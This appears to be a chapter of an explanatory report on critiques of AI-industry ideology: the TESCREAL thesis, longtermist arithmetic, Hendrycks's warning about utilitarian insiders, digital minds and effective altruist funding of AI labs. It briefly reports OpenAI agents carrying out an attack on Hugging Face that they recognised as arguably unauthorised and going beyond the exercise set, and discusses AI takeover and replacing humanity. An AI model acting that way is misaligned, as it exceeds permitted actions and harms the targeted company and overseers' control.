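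The shared vision is also real. Torres described it for general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023). Goertzel has written about uploaded minds that live indefinitely, and Kurzweil about turning the matter of the universe into intelligence. Altman invested $180 million in a company trying to lengthen human life and signed up with another that aims to preserve brains for uploading.

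Brennan accepts some of this critique even in a hostile reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan compares the movements to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise agree that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them.

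That objection is fair. In the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the movements. A person who buys bed nets through an effective altruist charity and reads LessWrong would meet this definition, even if they thought colonizing space was a ridiculous idea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist.

### The eugenics claim

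Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and governments used their ideas to justify sterilising people they considered unfit. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains how Gebru and Torres connect eugenics to AI. They describe a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. They count transhumanism as part of this wave. The biologist Julian Huxley links it to the first wave, because he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

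Other evidence includes a 1996 email to the Extropian mailing list, in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He disowned the email and apologised in 2023, but Torres objected that he had not withdrawn the claim. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought the effect would be too slow to matter. Globaia also cites a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people in the movement. Someone with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any.

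This shows that some influential members have held racist or eugenic ideas, and that parts of these movements prize IQ to an unpleasant degree, but not that all seven movements descend from eugenics. Effective altruism owes much more to Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries must help strangers who are starving. Effective altruists began by trying to keep poor people's children alive, whereas first-wave eugenicists wanted the poor to have fewer children. *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movements' ancestry. Its founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever died, a goal far removed from selective breeding.

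An idea's origins don't refute it. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. An ugly history matters if the old assumptions persist. Gebru and Torres think they do, because AI companies treat intelligence as a quantity of which more is always better. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up their thesis and argues that the humanity AI safety researchers hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people. Bristow and colleagues report a similar suspicion, that elites worry about extinction because few other harms from AI would reach them. People can test such claims by examining who gets hurt and what companies do about it, and the results would be just as serious whether or not Huxley had joined the Eugenics Society.

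Häggström calls this part of the paper "grievance archaeology". He also found that Gebru and Torres had shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out the rest of the sentence, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent to the problems Gebru works on, and is a reason to check the paper's other quotations.

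### The arithmetic of the far future

Longtermism supplies the calculation that could excuse present harm. Bostrom's conservative estimate of the number of future people assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, for a century each:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

By this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives. That estimate leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. When Bostrom includes them, he gets at least 10⁵⁸ people, which makes the same cut in risk worth 10⁵² lives.

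Future populations this large outweigh any present harm. Torres compares them with the 1.3 billion people living in severe poverty. If a donor could either save all of those people's lives or lower the risk of extinction by one in seven million, lowering the risk would save more lives in expectation, assuming 10¹⁶ future people. With 10⁵⁸, even a reduction of one in 10⁴⁸ would be enough. Nobody could measure so small a change, so people could claim that almost any project had achieved it.

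Some longtermists have drawn conclusions of this kind. Bostrom wrote that a disaster from which civilisation could recover might be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Eigenism* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" their effects over the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Globaia omits the words "in the first instance often", which makes the claim sound like a rule, though it is startling even with them.

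### Which premises can be refused?

A critic can agree that future people count but deny that it is a loss if people never come to exist. Many philosophers hold that how well people's lives go matters, but that the number of people is morally neutral. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and cutting the risk by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives instead of ten billion. But the view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain, as most people think it would be.

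Another assumption is that humanity would survive for a very long time if it escaped this danger. In a series of blog posts on how people inflate these estimates, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that other dangers would remain. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last only about ten more centuries. With a billion people per century, the expected future contains 10¹⁰ people instead of 10¹⁶, and the one-in-a-million cut saves 10,000 lives.

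Longtermists often reply that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Even a 1% chance that the risk later falls almost to zero would make the cut in risk worth about 100 million lives again. So disputing the inputs may not be enough to avoid the conclusion, and a critic may do better to object to the method.

*Eigenism* rejects impartiality, the premise that a stranger in the year 1,000,000 has the same claim on us as the people around us. This protects people in the present, but the same reasoning could excuse indifference to distant strangers today. An objection with fewer drawbacks is that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a larger total. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, even if this would save more lives. This objection applies well to AI companies because critics accuse them of causing harm, not just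 of failing to prevent it.

Brennan answers that longtermists mostly regard bets on tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve rather than instructions to follow, and that people who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and close. But Brennan admits that members of these movements have no principled way to decide where to stop following such arguments, and tend to change the subject when asked.

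In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to seize power are too weak, and that this weakens the case for longtermism. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system that would never disempower humanity to get it. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

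The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and the attack went ahead anyway. But a break-in at one company is far from an attempt to rule the world, and Thorstad is right that this larger claim needs a stronger argument.

Gebru and Torres have shown that longtermist arithmetic could be used to excuse almost anything, but it is much harder to find a company that used it to excuse something in particular. Amodei's recorded reason for not obtaining books legally was convenience, and OpenAI held Sama responsible for conditions in Nairobi. Companies with no interest in longtermism make the same kinds of excuses. Believing that one is saving humanity may make such excuses easier to accept, but nobody has shown that it did so for either decision.

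### The left's objection to the method

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that critics pay too much attention to longtermism's rich donors. She calls criticism of the donors correct but "desperately incomplete". She argues that the movement would still be harmful if all its money were clean, because it takes existing political and economic institutions for granted.

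Crary traces this to effective altruism's habit of judging actions from an abstract standpoint. A charity can count the lives that bed nets save, but it is much harder to put a number on a movement for Indigenous rights, whose purpose makes sense only to someone who knows who took the land and how. She thinks effective altruists therefore favour what they can measure, and treat the symptoms of injustice rather than its causes. Longtermists then extend the method to people who don't exist yet. Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, also wants it to focus on present poverty again, but Crary thinks this would leave the underlying fault in place.

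Crary's best example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could wipe out humanity, which makes a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors look secondary. MacAskill guesses that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. The remedies both men discuss, such as cleaner energy and international agreements, would leave the economic system largely as it is. Crary finds that both men's books barely acknowledge the people in poor countries who are already dying from the effects of warming.

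Brennan replies that longtermism should make climate change more important. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. If there would otherwise be 10¹⁶ future people, that is an expected loss of ten trillion lives. But Ord puts the existential risk from AI this century at one in ten, a hundred times higher, so a longtermist who trusts his figures will still work on AI. Brennan concludes that the disagreement is about facts. That is partly true, but Crary objects that the method overlooks people who are suffering now, and different estimates would not answer that objection.

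She goes too far in claiming that an abstract method disqualifies people from recognising injustice. Comparing the death rates of black and white mothers is abstract and quantitative, and it can reveal an injustice that no single case would. Governments also have to judge how much unborn people matter when they decide how much to spend now on preventing floods in 2150.

Crary also accuses the movement of having a racist strain. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for the long-run future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries were more innovative. He later added a note denying that their lives were intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally favour poorer countries. The passage illustrates the danger she describes, because it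 shows how someone who values people only for their effects on the distant future can start out believing in equality and end up ranking lives by economic output.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making, takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that powerful AI carries long-term risks. They object that longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, when societies could decide whether to allow it. They also object to treating experts' guesses as measured frequencies. They think the longtermist calculation looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count, so dignity and human rights are left out.

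Longtermists could accept one of their points without giving up longtermism. Violations of human rights can weaken democracies, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues suspect that forecasters neglect such indirect risks because they are hard to model. If so, even someone who cares only about the far future has a reason to defend courts and elections today.

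Loi and colleagues' political claims fit later events less well. They wrote that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that don't threaten companies' business, and that it fits well with the Trump administration's politics. A year later, OpenAI paused some of its training to its own disadvantage, and Amodei asked for a legal speed limit. Administration officials use "effective altruism" as an insult.

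### Opposite demands

Torres's account includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who hold opposing views on AI development. Andreessen has written that slowing AI costs lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building more powerful systems, backed if necessary by military strikes on data centres. Torres regards this as a dispute between closely related camps. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

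Accelerationism is only loosely related to longtermism. Belsunces Gonçalves describes Andreessen's view as a longtermist obligation, but the deaths Andreessen mentions come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now. His argument therefore works just as well for someone who never thinks about the distant future. Some accelerationists would even accept AI replacing humanity, which most safety advocates are trying to prevent.

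The disagreement also limits how much the thesis can explain. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can motivate criticism of general AI or reinforce its pursuit. If the same belief can lead one person to build superintelligence and another to try to ban it, knowing that someone holds it doesn't tell us which they will do, and that difference is what matters for people alive now. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

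Häggström once found it absurd to group safety advocates with accelerationists, but reading Torres helped him understand the idea better. Torres expects safety advocates to rejoin the race once they believe alignment is solved. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction and kept racing. He adds that until about 2022, safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing down. Torres's prediction fits Amodei, who wants time for alignment research before going further, but it poorly describes anyone who thinks no company should have the power to impose superintelligence on the world, however well it works.

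### Ideology or money?

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers ideology "no less integral" to the AI race. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that most people who build AI needn't share the ideology for this to be true, because the founders and funders set the direction.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) suggests instead that ideology helps to justify the race to build general AI more than it causes it. The paper traces general AI to choices by particular firms and investors with particular incentives, and argues that grand stories about human progress make those choices look inevitable.

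Nobody had a general AI product to sell in 2010, so profit can't easily explain DeepMind's founding that year, and Legg's beliefs and Tallinn's money explain it better. Some of the ambition to build general AI is older than any of these movements, since the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. But people from the movements kept that ambition alive when it was unfashionable and helped turn it into companies.

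Meta is harder for Gebru and Torres to explain. Zuckerberg set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025, when the commercial opportunity was obvious and his rivals were ahead. He would probably have done the same even if nobody had written about future people. Their thesis therefore explains how the race began much better than it explains why companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

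One of the paper's most useful arguments doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product for its intended use. A company that sells a system for detecting tumours can measure how many it misses, but nobody can list everything a general system should and shouldn't do. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped", and conclude that they are inherently unsafe. They want researchers to build well-defined tools instead. This would mean giving up a lot, because the same breadth lets one model write software, translate letters and prove theorems. But the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem rather well, because the models went far outside the exercise OpenAI had set them.

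## Hendrycks's critique of utilitarianism in AI companies

Gebru and Torres blame seven movements for the race to build general AI, while Dan Hendrycks mainly blames utilitarianism. He fears that this moral theory could lead people at AI companies to let humanity die out. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 warning about extinction from AI that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. AI Frontiers published his essay *Suicidal Compassion* in 2026, the day after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic.

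### The argument

Hendrycks is writing about total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing and has no favourites. The same amount of pleasure counts equally in a person, a shrimp or a machine, and equally in one's own daughter or a stranger's. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has praised Paul Farmer, a doctor who thought it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own child more than others. (Utilitarians can answer that children do better when their parents love them, as Hendrycks acknowledges.)

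His next premise is that AIs may become sentient and may get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. If so, the theory implies that the resources should go to the AIs, even if humanity then dies out. Finally, he argues that people who lean towards this theory hold influential posts. He thinks Anthropic has the most such people, and that effective altruists also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

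The danger Hendrycks describes doesn't require anyone to want people dead. If the public voted to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian employee might think this would lock in a much worse future, and release an AI able to overrule the voters. The employee might hope humanity would survive, but consider the risk worth taking.

A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality just because he dislikes where it leads. Slave owners also disliked where it led, since it required them to free their slaves. This is a fair warning against trusting intuitions that suit us. Still, almost any moral theory relies on some intuitions, and the belief that it would be wrong to wipe out humanity is one of the firmest.

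### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster is a hypothetical being that gains so much from whatever it consumes that total wellbeing rises each time someone sacrifices something to it. Maximizing total wellbeing would therefore mean giving it everything.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how software could play this part. They imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. If there are 1,000 units of energy, each enough to keep one person alive for a month, and every month of life is equally good, the totals are as follows.

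| Share of energy for people | Months of human life | Months of digital life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 60,000 | 60,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 119,988 | 119,988.1 |
| None | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Every unit that people give up adds 119 months to the total, so a total utilitarian has no reason to stop before the last row. Software makes a better utility monster than a greedy billionaire, because a spare computer can always run another copy, while another million dollars hardly improves a billionaire's life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, or feel pleasures that no human brain can.

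*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that outweighs people and many minds that do so together. The difference doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, but it does to someone who finds the utility monster repulsive because one creature takes everything. Ten digital minds living modestly on one person's energy aren't greedy, and if they are conscious, it's harder to explain why their ten lives should count for less than that person's.

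All of this assumes that machines can feel, and nobody knows whether they can. A total utilitarian who thinks machines will never feel anything has to regard a world of machines without people as worthless. Specialists also disagree about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance.

### What Shulman and Bostrom wrote

Hendrycks cites this paper as evidence that some philosophers are comfortable with surrendering the future to AIs. He accepts that it doesn't go as far as giving AIs everything. It describes a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which he compares to keeping humans in a terrarium.

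Hendrycks reports the numbers correctly, but the comparison is misleading. Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds will create astronomical wealth. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01% of its wealth would be 100 times everything people own today. They suggest that, to an ordinary person, a split that gives humans 0.01% and AIs the rest could be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything. To a total utilitarian, the same split is about 99.99% as good as AIs getting everything. They therefore recommend making such a compromise more likely and both extremes less likely.

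The paper does contain the conclusion that alarms Hendrycks. It says that if digital minds of this kind already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to "let humanity perish" once people were no longer useful. But it immediately adds that many ethical views reject this, and warns that a naive way of respecting digital minds' interests could be disastrous for humanity.

Hendrycks suspects that the sliver for humans is a way to avoid an unpopular conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom say it is partly a hedge against being wrong about ethics. Someone might be 90% confident in total utilitarianism and 10% confident that only humans matter. If each theory scores outcomes from 0 to 100, the expected scores are

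everything to AIs: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

the 99.99% split: 0.9 × 99.99 + 0.1 × 90 ≈ 99

everything to humans: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

So even a fairly convinced utilitarian has a sincere reason to prefer the split. But if the split isn't available, the same person would choose the AIs, as Hendrycks predicts. The hedge also fails if the utilitarian thinks the digital minds' wellbeing raises the stakes more than a thousandfold, because then even 0.01% of it is too much to give up. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give everything to the digital minds, though they find it more plausible to reserve something for people.

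Shulman and Bostrom also point out that digital minds pose a problem for people who aren't utilitarians, which Hendrycks leaves out. Suppose a government gives every citizen an equal income and one vote. If 800 billion digital minds became citizens alongside eight billion humans, humans would get about 1% of the money and 1% of the votes. This result follows from equal treatment alone, without any belief in maximising wellbeing. They think limits on how fast digital minds may multiply could be fair, since societies would surely limit human births if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

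Hendrycks is right to worry whether any such compromise would last. A group with 0.01% of the world's resources would depend on the goodwill of those who hold the rest, and the paper itself treats this as the harder problem. It suggests creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans.

### Would replacement be a loss?

Hendrycks quotes Torres's criticism of longtermists, but the two view extinction differently. In 2025 Torres distinguished between going extinct, a process, and being extinct, the condition that follows. People who agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone can disagree about what would be wrong with a world without people.

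Torres uses the term "equivalence views" for views on which extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. On these views, it would be horrific if AIs killed eight billion people, whatever the world was like afterwards, but nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children and left the planet to machines. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications.

Further-loss views also count what disappears with humanity. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes singing, friendship and jokes, all of which a galaxy of contented machines might lack. A total utilitarian counts the loss of future wellbeing, which happy machines could supply instead. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that an asteroid could end all future civilisation but an AI catastrophe might not.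 Total utilitarianism can therefore rank an asteroid as the worst possible disaster and still count replacement by happy AIs as an improvement. This supports Hendrycks's reading of what utilitarianism implies.

People with pro-extinction views think it would be better if there were no people, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy nature. Most of them think killing is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants people to stop having children. Someone who thinks existence is mostly suffering would hardly want to fill the universe with new minds, so these pessimists are unlikely to support anyone who wants AI to take over.

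Utilitarians have a practical reason to fear most AI takeovers. As a commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* says, an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, including that of AIs. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that someone who wants a future full of strange and varied minds can't get it by handing control to an AI that would crowd out all the others. This is a good reason for a utilitarian to work on alignment, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's deeper worry about what utilitarians would do with an AI that shared their values.

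### Who believes this?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks divides the industry's successionists into utilitarians, who want more wellbeing, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence. He considers the utilitarians more dangerous because he thinks they are more common among AI leaders and sound kinder.

Hendrycks takes his numbers from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Hendrycks, Critch thinks roughly one in ten AI professionals could accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than people, and about 5% could accept it because AIs will be fitter to survive. In an earlier post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed okay with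 causing human extinction. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey.

Hundreds of conversations are some evidence, but Critch's colleagues aren't a random sample. If people with successionist views were twice as likely as others to discuss them with him, 10% of his conversations would mean only about 5% of the field. Some people may also hide such views, which would make his figure too low. Michael Druggan, for example, announced that his posts on AI philosophy were the reason he was no longer at xAI. If the 10% and 5% groups don't overlap, they add up to 15%, more than the highest figure Critch gave in 2024.

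The 10% also doesn't measure what Hendrycks uses it for. A person can think AIs would be morally superior because they would be more honest or less cruel, without caring about total wellbeing. Critch's 2024 post lists six attitudes that lead to successionism, including anger at humanity, romantic love for an AI and the feeling that AIs are humanity's children. None of the six is a wish to maximise wellbeing, although a willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future comes close.

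Critch's better argument is that a small minority could do a lot of damage. He expects some businesses to automate until they can trade with each other and no longer need people as workers or customers. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this if the AIs faithfully obeyed owners who didn't mind humanity dying out.

The most explicit public statements come from people Hendrycks classes as accelerationists. One is Rich Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning but doesn't run a frontier AI company. He has said that "we should not resist succession". Asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if humanity were really holding the universe back. Sutton seems to think that condition could be met, but few people would accept extinction even if it were.

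Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has much more power, since he and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at its parent company, but the evidence about his views is second-hand. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in a book that Page, at Musk's birthday party in 2015, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Page also accused Musk of speciesism, meaning prejudice in favour of one's own species. These remarks suggest that Page would let AIs compete freely with people, but not necessarily that he wants people gone. A *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls the lack of concern about AI pushing humanity aside a niche position with influential believers, which seems about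 right.

Hendrycks's evidence that there are utilitarians inside the companies consists mostly of friendships and marriages between Anthropic's leaders and founders of effective altruism. Utilitarianism is certainly more common in that movement than among the public, but a person can join the movement without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks has credited 80,000 Hours, the movement's career charity, with turning him towards AI safety, and he denies being an advocate of the movement. He has also advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic, which gives readers another reason to want better evidence than personal ties.

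Someone with ties to effective altruism would need to hold several further views before being willing to risk human extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 employees with such ties lean utilitarian, half of those prefer the total version, half of those think AIs will be happier than people, and a tenth of those would risk human extinction for that added happiness. That leaves one or two people. Hendrycks could fairly answer that one or two might be enough if they were senior and had access to the most capable models.

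Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the company employees he names would endorse human extinction. His two examples of people open to AI control have both worked at Forethought, a think tank, so neither example shows what anyone at a frontier company would do. One of them, Tom Davidson, was comparing a takeover by AI with a takeover by a single human, not with democracy. The other, Matthew Adelstein, argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which is much closer to what Hendrycks fears.

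Effective altruists also reply that they have spent years trying to prevent human extinction, and have funded much of the research on how to do it. This is strong evidence that they would not welcome a massacre. It is weaker evidence that they want humans to remain in charge forever, because some of their leading thinkers use the word "human" unusually broadly. Torres notes that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By that definition, machines could replace everyone alive without humanity going extinct. People who work on extinction risk could help by saying whether they would count such a replacement as extinction.

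### Keeping utilitarians out

Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism a severe "insider threat". He expects companies to need fewer human researchers as AI automates their work. He thinks the American government could then block utilitarians' influence on AI, but he doesn't say how.

Hendrycks reasonably objects on democratic grounds that a few employees shouldn't use a philosophy most people reject to settle everyone's future. But that is an argument for public control over the most important decisions, whatever the employees believe. It would apply equally if they held Hendrycks's own philosophy, which hardly anyone has voted for either.

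A government that screened employees for their moral views would soon face legal obstacles. Judge Lin ruled in August that the Trump administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and Hegseth had mocked the company's "effective altruism" when he announced his ban. Officials with the power to exclude utilitarians could easily use it against anyone who annoyed them. They would also have trouble identifying dangerous utilitarians, because someone willing to release an AI against the public's wishes would be willing to lie about their moral views.

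Companies and regulators could restrict actions instead. They could require several people to approve any change to a model's values and any release of a highly capable model, and let outside inspectors check the records. These rules would stop a reckless utilitarian, as well as an accelerationist, a foreign spy or a chief executive seeking more power. The timing Hendrycks suggests is also a problem, because once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will be left to object if the government itself wants to misuse AI.

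### Eigenism

Hendrycks also wants AIs to follow a different moral theory, which he set out in *Eigenism* three months before his essay. Each agent adds up everyone's wellbeing, but gives more weight to those who carry more of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships:

S = Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the wellbeing of individual *i*, and *c*ᵢ is that individual's connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. The formula gives utilitarianism if *c* is 1 for everybody, and pure selfishness if *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent may save their own child from a fire before two strangers.

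One of his examples is a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. Suppose the parks are worth one unit of wellbeing to each of 2.7 million residents, and the monster, a machine, would gain 100 million units from the supercomputer. A utilitarian mayor would sell. If the mayor instead weights wellbeing by connectedness to the city, with residents at 1 and the machine at 0.001, the machine's gain counts for only 100,000 and the mayor keeps the parks. But if the machine would gain 10 billion, that counts for 10 million and the mayor sells, so a small weight only raises the gain needed to justify the sale.

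Hendrycks's measure limits how much large numbers count. When several beings carry the same information, they share the credit for it, so a trillion similar AIs count for little more than one. He proves that adding any number of barely happy strangers to a flourishing community makes things worse by this measure, because they take some of the credit from happier people.

The proof assumes that the newcomers are less happy than the people already there, but his essay is about AIs that might be far happier. Suppose people have a wellbeing of 10 and together carry their community's whole pattern, so their score is 1 × 10 = 10. If AIs with a wellbeing of 1,000 replace them and carry only a tenth of the pattern, such as its language and general knowledge, the new score is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. In this example, Eigenism recommends replacement whenever the AIs are more than ten times as happy as people,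 although Hendrycks says it doesn't recommend replacing humans.

An appendix to the paper considers giving each additional unit of wellbeing less weight. If the formula used ln(*w* + 1) in place of *w* for everyone, people would score about 2.4 and the AIs 0.7, so people would be safe in this case. That protection would depend on an assumption about wellbeing as well as on connectedness. The paper also leaves open how best to measure connectedness, though almost every verdict depends on that measure.

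Hendrycks hopes AIs will also become more connected to people, because an AI that has shared years of private history with someone would lose part of itself if that person died. But Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that people may come to feel closer to the AIs they work with than to human strangers on the other side of the world, in which case a theory based on closeness would favour the AIs. An AI that put its own users first would also care least about people who had never used one.

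Partiality has uncomfortable results among humans too. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* points to a table of estimates in the paper that gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The commenter also asks whether Eigenism would excuse racism and sexism, since people may be more connected to others like themselves. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but the estimates in the table don't support his denial.

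People can reject replacing humans with happier machines without ranking strangers below their pets. The rights that forbid a surgeon from killing one patient to save five would also forbid killing or disempowering people to make room for the machines. Those rights protect a farmer who has never been online as much as a resident of Chicago, however happy the machines would be.

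## Effective altruist money in AI companies and the attacks on it

Hendrycks's evidence about Anthropic consists largely of friendships and marriages, but the financial ties are better documented. Effective altruists helped finance both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's shares could soon make their movement far richer than ever. Some critics say this has tied effective altruists to an industry they should be stopping, while the Trump administration accuses them of trying to strangle it.

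### A grant with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that mostly gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. That was almost a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever collected. Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why it proposed a partnership instead. The foundation got no shares and expected the main benefit to come from being close to OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage work on alignment and future policy problems. The foundation reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied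 the risks.

Two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy at the time and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this when it announced the grant. Readers could therefore give its judgement less weight, but that judgement still wasn't independent.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the foundation's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought the endorsement mattered more to OpenAI than the money, because a respected funder was now vouching for it as a safety project. Critics now make the same complaint about Anthropic.

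Defenders reply that the grant had little effect on how fast OpenAI moved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the movement's forum, a commenter who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it. The most likely difference, in the commenter's view, was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019.

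Another commenter answered that a laboratory can survive and still depend on luck for its breakthroughs. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, with $100 million and 73% with $130 million. The defender objected that investors also fund smaller signs of progress, so OpenAI could have raised the missing money elsewhere. That seems likely, given how much its founders had been promised.

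It is just as hard to show that the board seat did any good. The defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them, but admitted that nobody can easily prove what one director changed. Karnofsky's objections to the capped-profit plan didn't stop it. He left the board in 2021, and Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Two years later she helped to dismiss Altman, and people from the movement then lost the real power they had held over OpenAI.

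### Three investors

Anthropic's first investors came largely from effective altruist circles. In 2021 it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz also investing. The following year it raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known effective altruist donor. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. FTX put in about $500 million, roughly 70% of the total from both rounds, but its shares carried no voting rights.

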